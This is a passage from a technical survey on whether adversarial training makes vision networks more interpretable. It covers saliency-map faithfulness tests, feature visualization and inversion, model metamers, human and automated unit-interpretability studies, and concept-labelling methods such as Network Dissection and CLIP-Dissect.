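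Stability alone does not make a map faithful. Bansal and colleagues found that as they averaged over more noisy copies of the image, a standard ResNet-50's SmoothGrad map grew up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradient of a robust ResNet-50, even though the two networks make different mistakes. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during backpropagation, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377, where 1 means identical. Cleaning up a standard network's map can thus hide real differences between that network and a robust one. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the robust network's plain gradient is already clean.

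### Tests that avoid both blanking and retraining

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, object to both blanking pixels and retraining networks. In their own test, they add a scaled-down copy of the map to the image:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\varepsilon a$$

Here *a* is the attribution map and ε is a scaling factor of 0.1, not a perturbation budget. The test repeats this step several times and compares how fast the network's accuracy falls with how fast it falls when random noise is added instead. A faithful map should change the important pixels most and so cause the steepest fall.

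One study compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, which showed colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The networks were a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which tracks the uncertainty in its weights from layer to layer. The robust networks' maps were not generally more faithful. Some attribution methods did better on those networks and others did not. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were the only methods that beat random noise on every network, and plain gradients did best on the Bayesian one.

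This result has little bearing on adversarial training because none of the networks were adversarially trained. The test may also be biased against robust networks. Adding a gradient map to an image is close to a simple adversarial attack, so a network that resists small changes should lose less accuracy regardless of how good its map is. Comparing with random noise corrects only for resistance to noise. The test also favors plain gradients, because they point in the direction that changes the output fastest.

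Nielsen and colleagues' results for the older tests are more informative. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, Integrated Gradients ranked first of six methods on Deletion and last on Insertion, and Grad-CAM did the opposite. These rankings compare methods on a single network and use its accuracy instead of its confidence, so a difference in confidence between networks can't explain the contradiction. Nielsen and colleagues blame the blanked pixels. If they are right, correcting the scores for confidence alone would not make Deletion and Insertion reliable.

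### Recent tests on adversarially trained networks

Two more recent studies use ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. The altered images look more natural, so researchers can test the original network without retraining it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports ROAD scores, where higher means more faithful, for 1,000 images per dataset. All the networks being compared had classified these images correctly.

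| Dataset | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, robust | Integrated Gradients, standard | Integrated Gradients, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training clearly raised the score for Integrated Gradients on two of the three datasets and hardly changed it for plain gradients. The Imagenette network is a poor test case because it classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly even after adversarial training, which cut its accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 70.8%.

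Adversarial training made the maps much more convincing to people but barely more faithful, as measured by ROAD. The researchers showed plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the standard networks and 2.99 for the robust ones. Their average agreement that they trusted the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. The ROAD scores for plain gradient maps on these two datasets changed by only −0.01 and +0.03.

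Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, found no such visual improvement in classifiers for American and German traffic signs. At an L∞-style budget of 0.01, adversarial training made a VGG-16 network's maps noisier on the American signs, and slightly less sparse by the Gini index. A budget of 0.1 gave cleaner-looking maps but lowered accuracy from 97% to 93%. They mainly studied pruning, which removes the least important weights from a network. On the American signs, the plain gradients of nearly all the pruned networks were more faithful by the ROAD metric than those of both the standard and the adversarially trained network.

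ROAD compares how steeply accuracy falls, though, and a pruned network may simply cope less well with missing pixels.

### Which results survive a change of metric

Plain gradients scored better on robust networks than on standard ones in localization, in both kinds of retraining test and on BlockMNIST. Localization rewards any map that marks the object, retraining tests a new network, and BlockMNIST is artificial, but no single flaw could produce all the results. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It was large on DiffROAR and close to zero on ROAD, even though both tests included CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Integrated Gradients also scored better on robust networks in localization, on BlockMNIST and on two of the three ROAD datasets.

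For Grad-CAM and most perturbation methods, there is only weak evidence that maps from robust networks are more faithful. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, these methods' maps improved on robust networks only under Deletion, where lower confidence is enough to improve the score, and got worse under Insertion. Occlusion maps did improve on BlockMNIST, but each image there has only two blocks to choose between. Nourelahi and colleagues left out ROAR because it would have taken too much computing, so the retraining tests that favoured plain gradients have yet to be run on these methods at ImageNet scale.

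## Do feature visualization and representation inversion work better on robust networks?

Saliency maps score the pixels of an existing image, while feature visualization and representation inversion produce new pictures. These pictures are far easier to recognize when they come from adversarially trained networks, and an experiment with human participants confirms this for inversion. It is less certain that a recognizable picture describes a unit correctly.

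### The two optimization problems

Let *R*(*x*) be the list of activations that an image *x* produces in some layer, usually the last one before the class scores, and let *R*ᵢ(*x*) be the activation of unit *i*. Feature visualization looks for the image that activates the unit most:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x}\; R_i(x)$$

Representation inversion looks for an image whose activations match those of a target image:

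$$x' = \arg\min_{x}\; \|R(x)-R(x_{\text{target}})\|_2$$

Feature visualization and representation inversion can both start from random noise, a plain grey image or an unrelated photograph. They change the pixels in small gradient steps while the network's weights stay fixed. Each step follows the direction that raises the unit's activation or, for inversion, reduces the distance between the image's representation and the target representation.

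On a standard network, this is almost the same calculation as an adversarial attack. Many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the unit, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, so the activation rises long before anything recognizable appears. The final picture usually looks like fine-grained static or like the starting image. The optimization has still succeeded, because the picture activates the unit strongly.

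### Adding priors to get recognizable pictures

To get recognizable pictures from standard networks, researchers add a prior, a preference for images that look natural. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) adds a total variation penalty to the inversion problem. In its simplest form, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while a smooth ramp from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1/3, so the optimization avoids static.

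Other methods blur the picture between steps or penalize high frequencies directly. Jitter shifts the picture randomly by a few pixels before each step, so that only patterns that still work after a small shift can build up. Some researchers search only among the outputs of an image generator. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used optimization to show what GoogLeNet responds to at different layers.

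A picture made with a prior reflects both the prior and the network, and it is hard to separate the two. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* and add that a prior may hide features the network uses. Priors also don't always help enough. Olah and colleagues used them and still found that the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer before the class scores did not seem to stand for meaningful ideas.

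### Visualization and inversion without priors

Engstrom and colleagues propose building the preference into training instead. People ignore small perturbations, so a network that learns to ignore them too may use features more like the ones people use. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet and the full ImageNet, and compared them with standard networks. On unaltered images from Restricted ImageNet, the robust network was 92.39% accurate and the standard one was 98.01% accurate. On ImageNet, the robust network's accuracy was 57.90% and the standard one's was 76.13%.

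Inversion started from a random photograph or from noise and took 10,000 gradient steps, with no prior. On the standard network, the result had nearly the same activations as the target image but still looked like the starting image. On the robust network, the result looked like the target, though not exactly the same. The robust network also gave recognizable reconstructions of artificial patterns and of objects from classes that were not in its training data.

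Inversion can also blend two photographs. Engstrom and colleagues averaged the activations of two photographs in varying proportions and inverted the averages. On the robust network, this gave a plausible sequence of pictures from one photograph to the other. On the standard network, the pictures looked much like the overlaid photographs that the optimization had started from.

Feature visualization improved in the same way on the robust network. Maximizing a unit's activation produced the same recognizable concept whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that concept. When the search started from a photograph and stopped as soon as the unit became the most active in its layer, it added a feature, such as stripes, and left the rest of the scene intact.

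All these results are example pictures without scores, although Engstrom and colleagues chose many of the images and units at random. Their only measurement of inversion was how far the starting image must change for its activations to match the target's. They limited the L2 size of the change and recorded how close the activations could get, as a fraction of the size of the target's activations. Small changes were enough for a close match on the standard network, while the robust network required changes much larger than its training budget of 3. This rules out the nearly invisible changes that make inversion fail on standard networks, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting picture looks like the target.

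An unrecognizable inversion can also correctly show which differences between images a standard network's layer ignores. Adversarial training makes inversions more recognizable by changing the network, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the tool explains standard networks.

### Scoring the pictures with other networks

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested a related task, generating images of a whole class. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its training images, drew a blurry starting image from it, and took gradient steps towards the class on a robust ResNet-50. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier called Inception labels each image confidently and the set covers many classes. BigGAN and WGAN-GP, included for comparison,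 are networks built specifically to generate images.

| Source of the images | Inception Score, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.22 |
| WGAN-GP | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN on ImageNet even though it classified only 45% of ImageNet images correctly. But BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of Inception's internal features for generated and real images. BigGAN's pictures scored 7.4 and the robust classifier's scored 36.0, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so Inception can classify them with high confidence even if they don't look entirely real.

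The same method fills in missing parts of photographs, sharpens small ones and turns horses into zebras. The gain in sharpening was small. For photographs enlarged eightfold, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel accuracy, was 21.53 with the robust classifier and 21.30 with ordinary interpolation. Visualizations can also reveal flaws in what a network has learned. In the horse and zebra experiment, the method changed the background instead of the animal when it used classifiers trained with L∞ attacks, apparently because they had learned to tell the two classes apart by the background.

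Later work used robust classifiers inside larger image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier produces better images than guiding it with a standard one. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a classifier trained with a small perturbation budget, which stays accurate enough to both classify and generate images.

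Santurkar and colleagues did not score a standard classifier, so their results do not show how much adversarial training helped. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) compared standard and robust networks on a small scale, training one of each under the same conditions on CIFAR-10 and on 150 ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s and the ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s, and the robust ones were trained with L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. To score inversion, Boychev fed each original image and its reconstruction to Inception and measured the distance between their features in a middle layer. The table gives the distances for two sets of images per dataset.

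| Measure | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet subset, standard | ImageNet subset, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.2% | 85% | 70.1% | 55.8% |
| FID of generated class pictures | 152.29 | 88.25 | 237.53 | 81.2 |
| Inversion distance, first set | 30.1 | 20.05 | 23.3 | 12.84 |
| Inversion distance, second set | 30.07 | 21.18 | 26.75 | 14.91 |

The robust networks did better on every measure of picture quality, but their FID was still far from that of real images, which was 5.39 on CIFAR-10 and 7.62 on the ImageNet subset. Both quality measures depend on Inception, so Santurkar and colleagues' warning about adversarial examples may apply here too. The inversion distances come from a few example pictures, and there was only one network of each kind per dataset.

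### Do people recognize the inverted images?

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed people images made by representation inversion. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one. Feather and colleagues made model metamers by inversion, starting from noise and using no prior. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the natural image and if the two images' activations matched much more closely than those of random image pairs.

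Adversarial training teaches a network to treat images that look the same to people as the same. Metamers test the reverse, whether images that the network treats as the same also look alike to people. A network could therefore learn what adversarial training teaches and still have metamers that people can't recognize.

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognized natural images about 89% of the time in an earlier laboratory version, and at least as often in the online experiments. For all ten standard vision networks, participants recognized metamers less often at later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last ones. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely less on texture, did not make metamers more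 recognizable.

All five adversarially trained networks, a mix of ResNet-50s and AlexNets (an older architecture), had significantly more recognizable metamers than standard networks of the same design. Setting aside other sources of variation, the type of training accounted for more than 85% of the variation in recognition. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. But people still recognized metamers from the late layers of every robust network much less often than natural images. The recognition rates also probably overstate how recognizable the metamers are, because people choosing from only 16 categories can beat guessing even on severely distorted pictures.

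Feather and colleagues also compared adversarial training to using a prior, by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty when making metamers for a standard AlexNet. The penalty made the metamers more recognizable, but not as recognizable as those from an adversarially trained AlexNet without it. It also tended to worsen the match between the metamers' activations and those of the original images. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' objection that a prior improves the picture partly by making it less accurate about the network.

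More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust vision networks, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two AlexNets with modified architectures were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognizable metamers. That one was designed to avoid the distortions that come from skipping pixels when shrinking images between layers. Something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but a network's robustness is a poor predictor of how much.

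Other networks mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but recognized those from adversarially trained networks more often. Each standard network therefore seems to ignore differences between images in its own way, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

The benefit extends to networks that recognize spoken words. Training them on adversarially perturbed sound waves made their metamers more recognizable in four of five comparisons. Perturbing a later representation of the sound, modelled on the inner ear, helped more.

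### Vision transformers

Standard vision transformers have the same weakness as standard convolutional networks. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, report that a transformer can give images with unrelated content the same representation. Inversion also still relies on priors. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), for example, borrows statistics from convolutional networks to get clearer pictures from a transformer based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

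Adversarial training seems to help CLIP models too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) shows that the image encoders of robust CLIP models can turn features back into recognizable pictures. Different random starts gave different pictures, sometimes mirror images, but with the same content. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, the method can also generate a picture from a written description, which shows what the encoder associates with the words.

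*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one loosely modelled on human vision, which processes selected parts of an image. The second model's inversions show clearer object structure. But its robustness comes from its architecture rather than from adversarial training, and both sets of pictures use a prior, so this is only indirect evidence. The evidence also consists of example pictures, as it does for Engstrom and colleagues' convolutional networks. No experiment like Feather and colleagues' has yet compared standard and adversarially trained transformers.

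### Can a recognizable picture misdescribe a unit?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a feature visualization can be unrelated to how a unit responds to real photographs. They added a small circuit to a standard classifier that detects whether an input is a photograph or an artificial image produced during visualization. The circuit passes on the original unit's response to photographs but substitutes a different signal during visualization, so the visualization of a unit that responds to feathers might show a doughnut or even the Mona Lisa. Changing every visualization in the last layer this way lowered the classifier's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

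A second way to manipulate feature visualizations doesn't require a detector. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

Few people would modify their own network this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified one, Inception-V1. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a class's visualization were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than the activations from photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

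They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them is not enough to guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. A visualization shows where a unit's activation is highest, but doesn't show what it is elsewhere.

Robustness could help with the easier task of predicting whether an image's activation is closer to the unit's maximum or minimum. Geirhos and colleagues show that this is possible if the activation changes slowly enough everywhere and the limit on its rate of change is known. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.01 per unit of L2 distance. Every image within an L2 distance of 50 from the image that activates the unit most then has an activation of at least 0.5. But two images of 224 × 224 pixels can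 be up to 388 apart, so many images could fall outside this range. Adversarial training also limits sensitivity only near the training images, so it does not provide the guarantee their theorem needs.

In practice, feature visualizations of robust networks can also be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues tried both the fooling circuit and the silent units on Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The detector they had built for Inception-V1 still distinguished visualizations from photographs 99.19% of the time, which is accurate enough for the fooling circuit to work. The silent units again made the visualizations in a layer nearly identical, and the network's accuracy fell only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

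One encouraging difference was that visualizations and photographs activated the robust network's units at more similar levels, and some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualization did. The silent units therefore needed a lower threshold, which caused the small loss of accuracy. The more similar activations suggest that visualizations of robust units are closer to what the units respond to in practice. Repeating the Inception-V1 similarity check on a robust network would test this better.

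A simpler check, which Geirhos and colleagues recommend, is to compare a visualization with the photographs that activate the unit most. The few published examples from robust networks pass this check. For example, one unit in Boychev's CIFAR-10 network had a visualization that looked like a frog, and the photographs that activated the unit most were all of frogs. But the most activating photographs reveal little about a unit's weaker responses, and Olah and colleagues warn that a genuine visualization may show only one facet of what a unit represents.

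Geirhos and colleagues also found a hint that smoother units are easier to understand. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people interpreted a unit better from its visualizations if the direction of its gradient changed less during the first steps of optimization (a correlation of −0.36). Adversarial training tends to make gradients change more slowly, so it might also make units easier to interpret. However, people's scores did not correlate with a broader measure of how straight the optimization path was, and none of these units came from a robust network.

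## Can people predict what individual units respond to more easily in robust networks?

People find visualizations of robust networks' units easier to recognize, but that only helps interpretability if it lets them predict how the units respond to new images. In a large experiment, visualizations from one robust network helped people make these predictions more than visualizations from a standard network did. Photographs helped much more than either, and people who used them predicted about equally well for both networks.

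### The prediction task

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measures how well people understand a unit by having them predict its behaviour. A participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant also sees two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and guesses which is which. If the strongly activating reference images all contain feathers and one of the new photographs shows a parrot, the parrot is the obvious choice. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing gives 50%.

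The new images are always photographs. The reference images are ImageNet photographs in the natural version and feature visualizations in the synthetic version. Visualizations could in principle be more informative. Photographs that activate a unit that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, so a participant can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A visualization should contain only the feathers.

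The study mainly tested whether larger models and datasets make units easier to interpret, and they did not. The nine networks ranged from the old GoogLeNet to recent vision transformers and included an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers drew 84 random units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people, analysed the 76,000 responses that passed attention checks, and released the data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

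### Better visualizations, similar units

When shown visualizations, people predicted what units respond to significantly better for the robust ResNet-50 than for the standard one. The robust network also scored significantly higher than every other network in the comparison except GoogLeNet. The comparison covered seven convolutional networks and left out vision transformers, because there is no generally accepted way to make visualizations for them. Average accuracy was low for all seven networks, between about 55% and 75%.

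People who were shown photographs scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Photographs helped far more than visualizations for every network, including the robust one.

The photographs serve as a control because they show what a unit responds to without any optimization. If adversarial training had made units respond to simpler or more consistent patterns, people should have predicted their responses better from photographs too. The improvement therefore probably comes from the visualizations, which contain fewer of the adversarial patterns that optimization finds on standard networks. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' finding that visualizations and photographs activate units at more similar levels in a robust network than in a standard one.

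Zimmermann and colleagues could have missed a small improvement in how well people predict what units respond to, because they tested only enough units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. They also tested only one robust network, so their results are weak evidence about networks with other perturbation budgets or architectures.

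Lower accuracy might explain part of the gain with visualizations. Across the networks, scores with visualizations tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, and adversarial training lowers accuracy. A deliberately underfitted network, like the one Zhang and Zhu used for saliency maps, would have helped separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of adversarial training. The tie with GoogLeNet is also hard to interpret, because researchers developed the visualization method on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each unit to reduce this bias, but could not revisit every design choice.

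Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks. With visualizations, this was true for at most two networks, so people had little sense of when their answers were wrong.

### Less extreme images

The new photographs in the main experiment came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. To make the task harder, Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, first from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from the 95th and 85th. The reference images still came from the extremes.

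Even the first step reduced scores sharply with photographs and brought them close to chance with visualizations. Units that were easy to predict in the original task did not necessarily stay easy. The researchers checked 15 GoogLeNet units and found that their activations formed a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This is evidence against the possibility that moderately activating images belong to a separate kind of behaviour that the reference images don't show.

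The harder task was run only on the standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, so it is unknown whether people would still have an advantage with the robust network's visualizations when the photographs are less extreme.

### A shortcut in the task

Participants can sometimes choose correctly without understanding what activates the unit. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to.

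People should then have been guessing, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the standard ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer. In the original experiment, they chose correctly 83% and 80% of the time for these two networks. Subtracting the baselines leaves a gain of 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead.

Colin and colleagues did not measure a baseline for the robust ResNet-50. If it differs from the standard network's baseline by several points, that gap could hide or create a small difference in the scores with photographs. The shortcut may also affect the scores with visualizations, since a robust network should give clearer pictures of both what a unit responds to most and what it responds to least.

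### Scoring every unit automatically

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had earlier automated the task in a similar way to study both single units and combinations of units.

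Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two new photographs. The function *s*(*q*, *E*) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of reference images. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that sets how confident the choice is. Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while *q*⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the bracket equals 0.4 and *p* is above one half. If the bracket were zero, *p* would be one half. The machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

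Zimmermann and colleagues set α using only 5% of the units that people had judged. The machine scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. A perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 for single units, because the human scores are noisy. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units predicted to be easiest were easier than random ones, and those predicted to be hardest were harder.

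The score is affected by the same shortcut that Colin and colleagues found, because the formula gives a higher score when *q*⁻ matches the weakly activating images. Comparing the score with human scores can't reveal this problem, since the human scores are affected too.

### Where robust networks rank

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units, nearly all the units in 835 networks, using photographs as reference images. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The robust ResNet-50, trained with L2 attacks, ranked slightly below the standard ResNet-50. It also ranked lower when the researchers compared networks by the 5th percentile of their scores, which reflects their least interpretable units, instead of the average.

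This is further evidence against a general improvement in the units, and it doesn't depend on a small sample. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. One might therefore expect the robust network's lower accuracy to raise its score, but it still scored no higher than the standard network.

The robust ResNet-50 moved above the standard one when the new photographs came from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations. Of the nine networks in the human experiment, only GoogLeNet and the CLIP-trained ResNet-50 scored higher than the robust one. Photographs that activate a unit fairly strongly may therefore look more like its most activating photographs in the robust network than in the standard one. That would be an advantage, because a description based on the extremes would cover more of what the unit does. But nobody in the human experiment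 attempted this harder task on the robust network, so the result rests on the automated score.

The 835 networks include a few others trained partly on adversarial examples, such as an Inception-v3 and several EfficientNets trained with AdvProp, but the paper doesn't discuss their scores separately. It singles out only one robust network, so the ranking can't show how interpretability changes with the perturbation budget.

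### Pointing to and describing features

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues avoided the shortcut by removing the choice between two photographs. They compared six vision transformers, two with standard supervised training and four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP), which developers pretrain on very large datasets for use in many tasks. Because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, they tested features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from each model. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400 of them, from 377 people.

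In one task, participants saw a visualization of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it and heatmaps showing where it is active in them. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The score ranks the heatmap value at that point against the values elsewhere in the photograph, scaled so that an average value scores 0.5. If 80% of the pixels have a below-average value, a click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.75, because it is halfway in rank between the average and the maximum. A click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

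In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words. The researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the photographs and how closely participants' descriptions agreed. The four foundation models did worse on both tasks than the supervised transformer of the same size, which scored 86% on the clicking task, compared with 71% to 80% for the foundation models.

Two properties correlated with interpretability across the six models. One was locality, meaning how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. The other was agreement with people's broad similarity judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (correlation 0.84). Neither ImageNet accuracy nor performance on two other visual tasks significantly predicted interpretability.

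These correlations come from only six models, so they could easily reflect some other difference between the models. Locality and the clicking score also come from the same kind of heatmap, which might inflate their correlation. However, locality also had a correlation of 0.82 with the agreement between descriptions, and the researchers calculated that agreement from the text alone.

None of the six models was adversarially trained, and Colin and colleagues list robustness among the factors they did not examine. The sparser saliency maps of robust networks do not imply greater locality, although both properties have been measured with Hoyer sparsity. A sparse input gradient means that the output is sensitive to few pixels, while locality describes where an internal feature is active, so a network could have either without the other.

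Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the 2023 data to test whether units with a sharp, localized peak in their activation maps were easier to predict, and found no reliable relationship. They looked at individual units within each network, while Colin and colleagues compared averages across models, so both results could be true. Even if adversarial training made features more local, people might not find them easier to understand.

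Colin and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide to understanding. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. The clearer visualizations of robust networks could create the same false confidence, so people's impressions need to be checked against how well they can predict what units respond to.

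### What a correct prediction leaves out

Correctly predicting when a unit is active doesn't show what the network uses the unit for, and neither does a concept label. The 2023 task and the machine score measure only how a unit's activation relates to images, so a unit that responds reliably to feathers could score well and still have almost no effect on the final classification.

In an earlier experiment in 2021, Zimmermann and other colleagues asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. This tests whether people know which part of the image drives the unit, but it doesn't test the unit's effect on later layers.

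Colin and colleagues came closer by choosing the features that mattered most to a classifier's prediction on each of 559 images. They estimated importance by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it. This excludes many features that the classifier hardly uses, but participants only had to say where a feature appeared or what it represented, not predict how changing it would affect the classification.

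## Which concepts do the units of robust networks detect?

Labelling tools name what a unit responds to by comparing its activity with known concepts. Researchers using these tools have found more units that detect colours and textures in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, and usually fewer that detect objects and their parts.

### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection marks the area where a unit is most active, its top 0.5% of locations, and compares it with the labelled area of each concept. The labels come from Broden, an image collection that covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Activation maps are coarser than the images, so the researcher first enlarges each map to the size of its image. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

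$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M*ₖ(*x*) is the area marked for unit *k* in image *x*, and *L*_c(*x*) is the area labelled with concept *c*.

Suppose there are only two images. In the first, the unit's area is 60 pixels, a dog covers 200, and they overlap on 40, so together they cover 220. In the second, the unit's area is 40 pixels, a dog covers 100, and they don't overlap, so together they cover 140. The IoU for "dog" is 40/360, or 0.11. *Network Dissection* counts any unit above 0.04 as a detector and gives it only its best-scoring label. This unit would be a dog detector if no other concept scored higher, even though 60 of its 100 active pixels are not on a dog. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in that layer.

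The labels are less reliable for simple features. When people judged the labels of an AlexNet's interpretable units, they accepted 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted more of the labels that other people had written, 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first.

### Labelling with a vision-language model

Outlining concepts by hand is expensive, and a unit can only get a label that is in the collection. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the outlines with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their method first computes the match between every image and every word in a list. It then records the unit's average activation on each image, and finally picks the word that best fits the images that activate the unit most. The score for a word *t* is

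$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_i \log\big(1+w_i\,[\,p(t\mid x_i)-1\,]\big)-\log p(t)$$

where *p*(*t*|*x*ᵢ) is the probability that CLIP gives the word for image *x*ᵢ. The weight *w*ᵢ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The last term penalizes words that fit the top images of many units in the layer.

Oikarinen and Weng checked the method on the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. The method chose among the 1,000 class names and labeled 95% of units correctly with ImageNet images and 70.5% with Broden images. Hidden units have no known correct label, but Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. Because the method averages over the whole image, it ignores where a unit is active. This makes low-level concepts harder to detect,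 and the method sometimes gives a unit a label that is too complex.

### Colours instead of dogs

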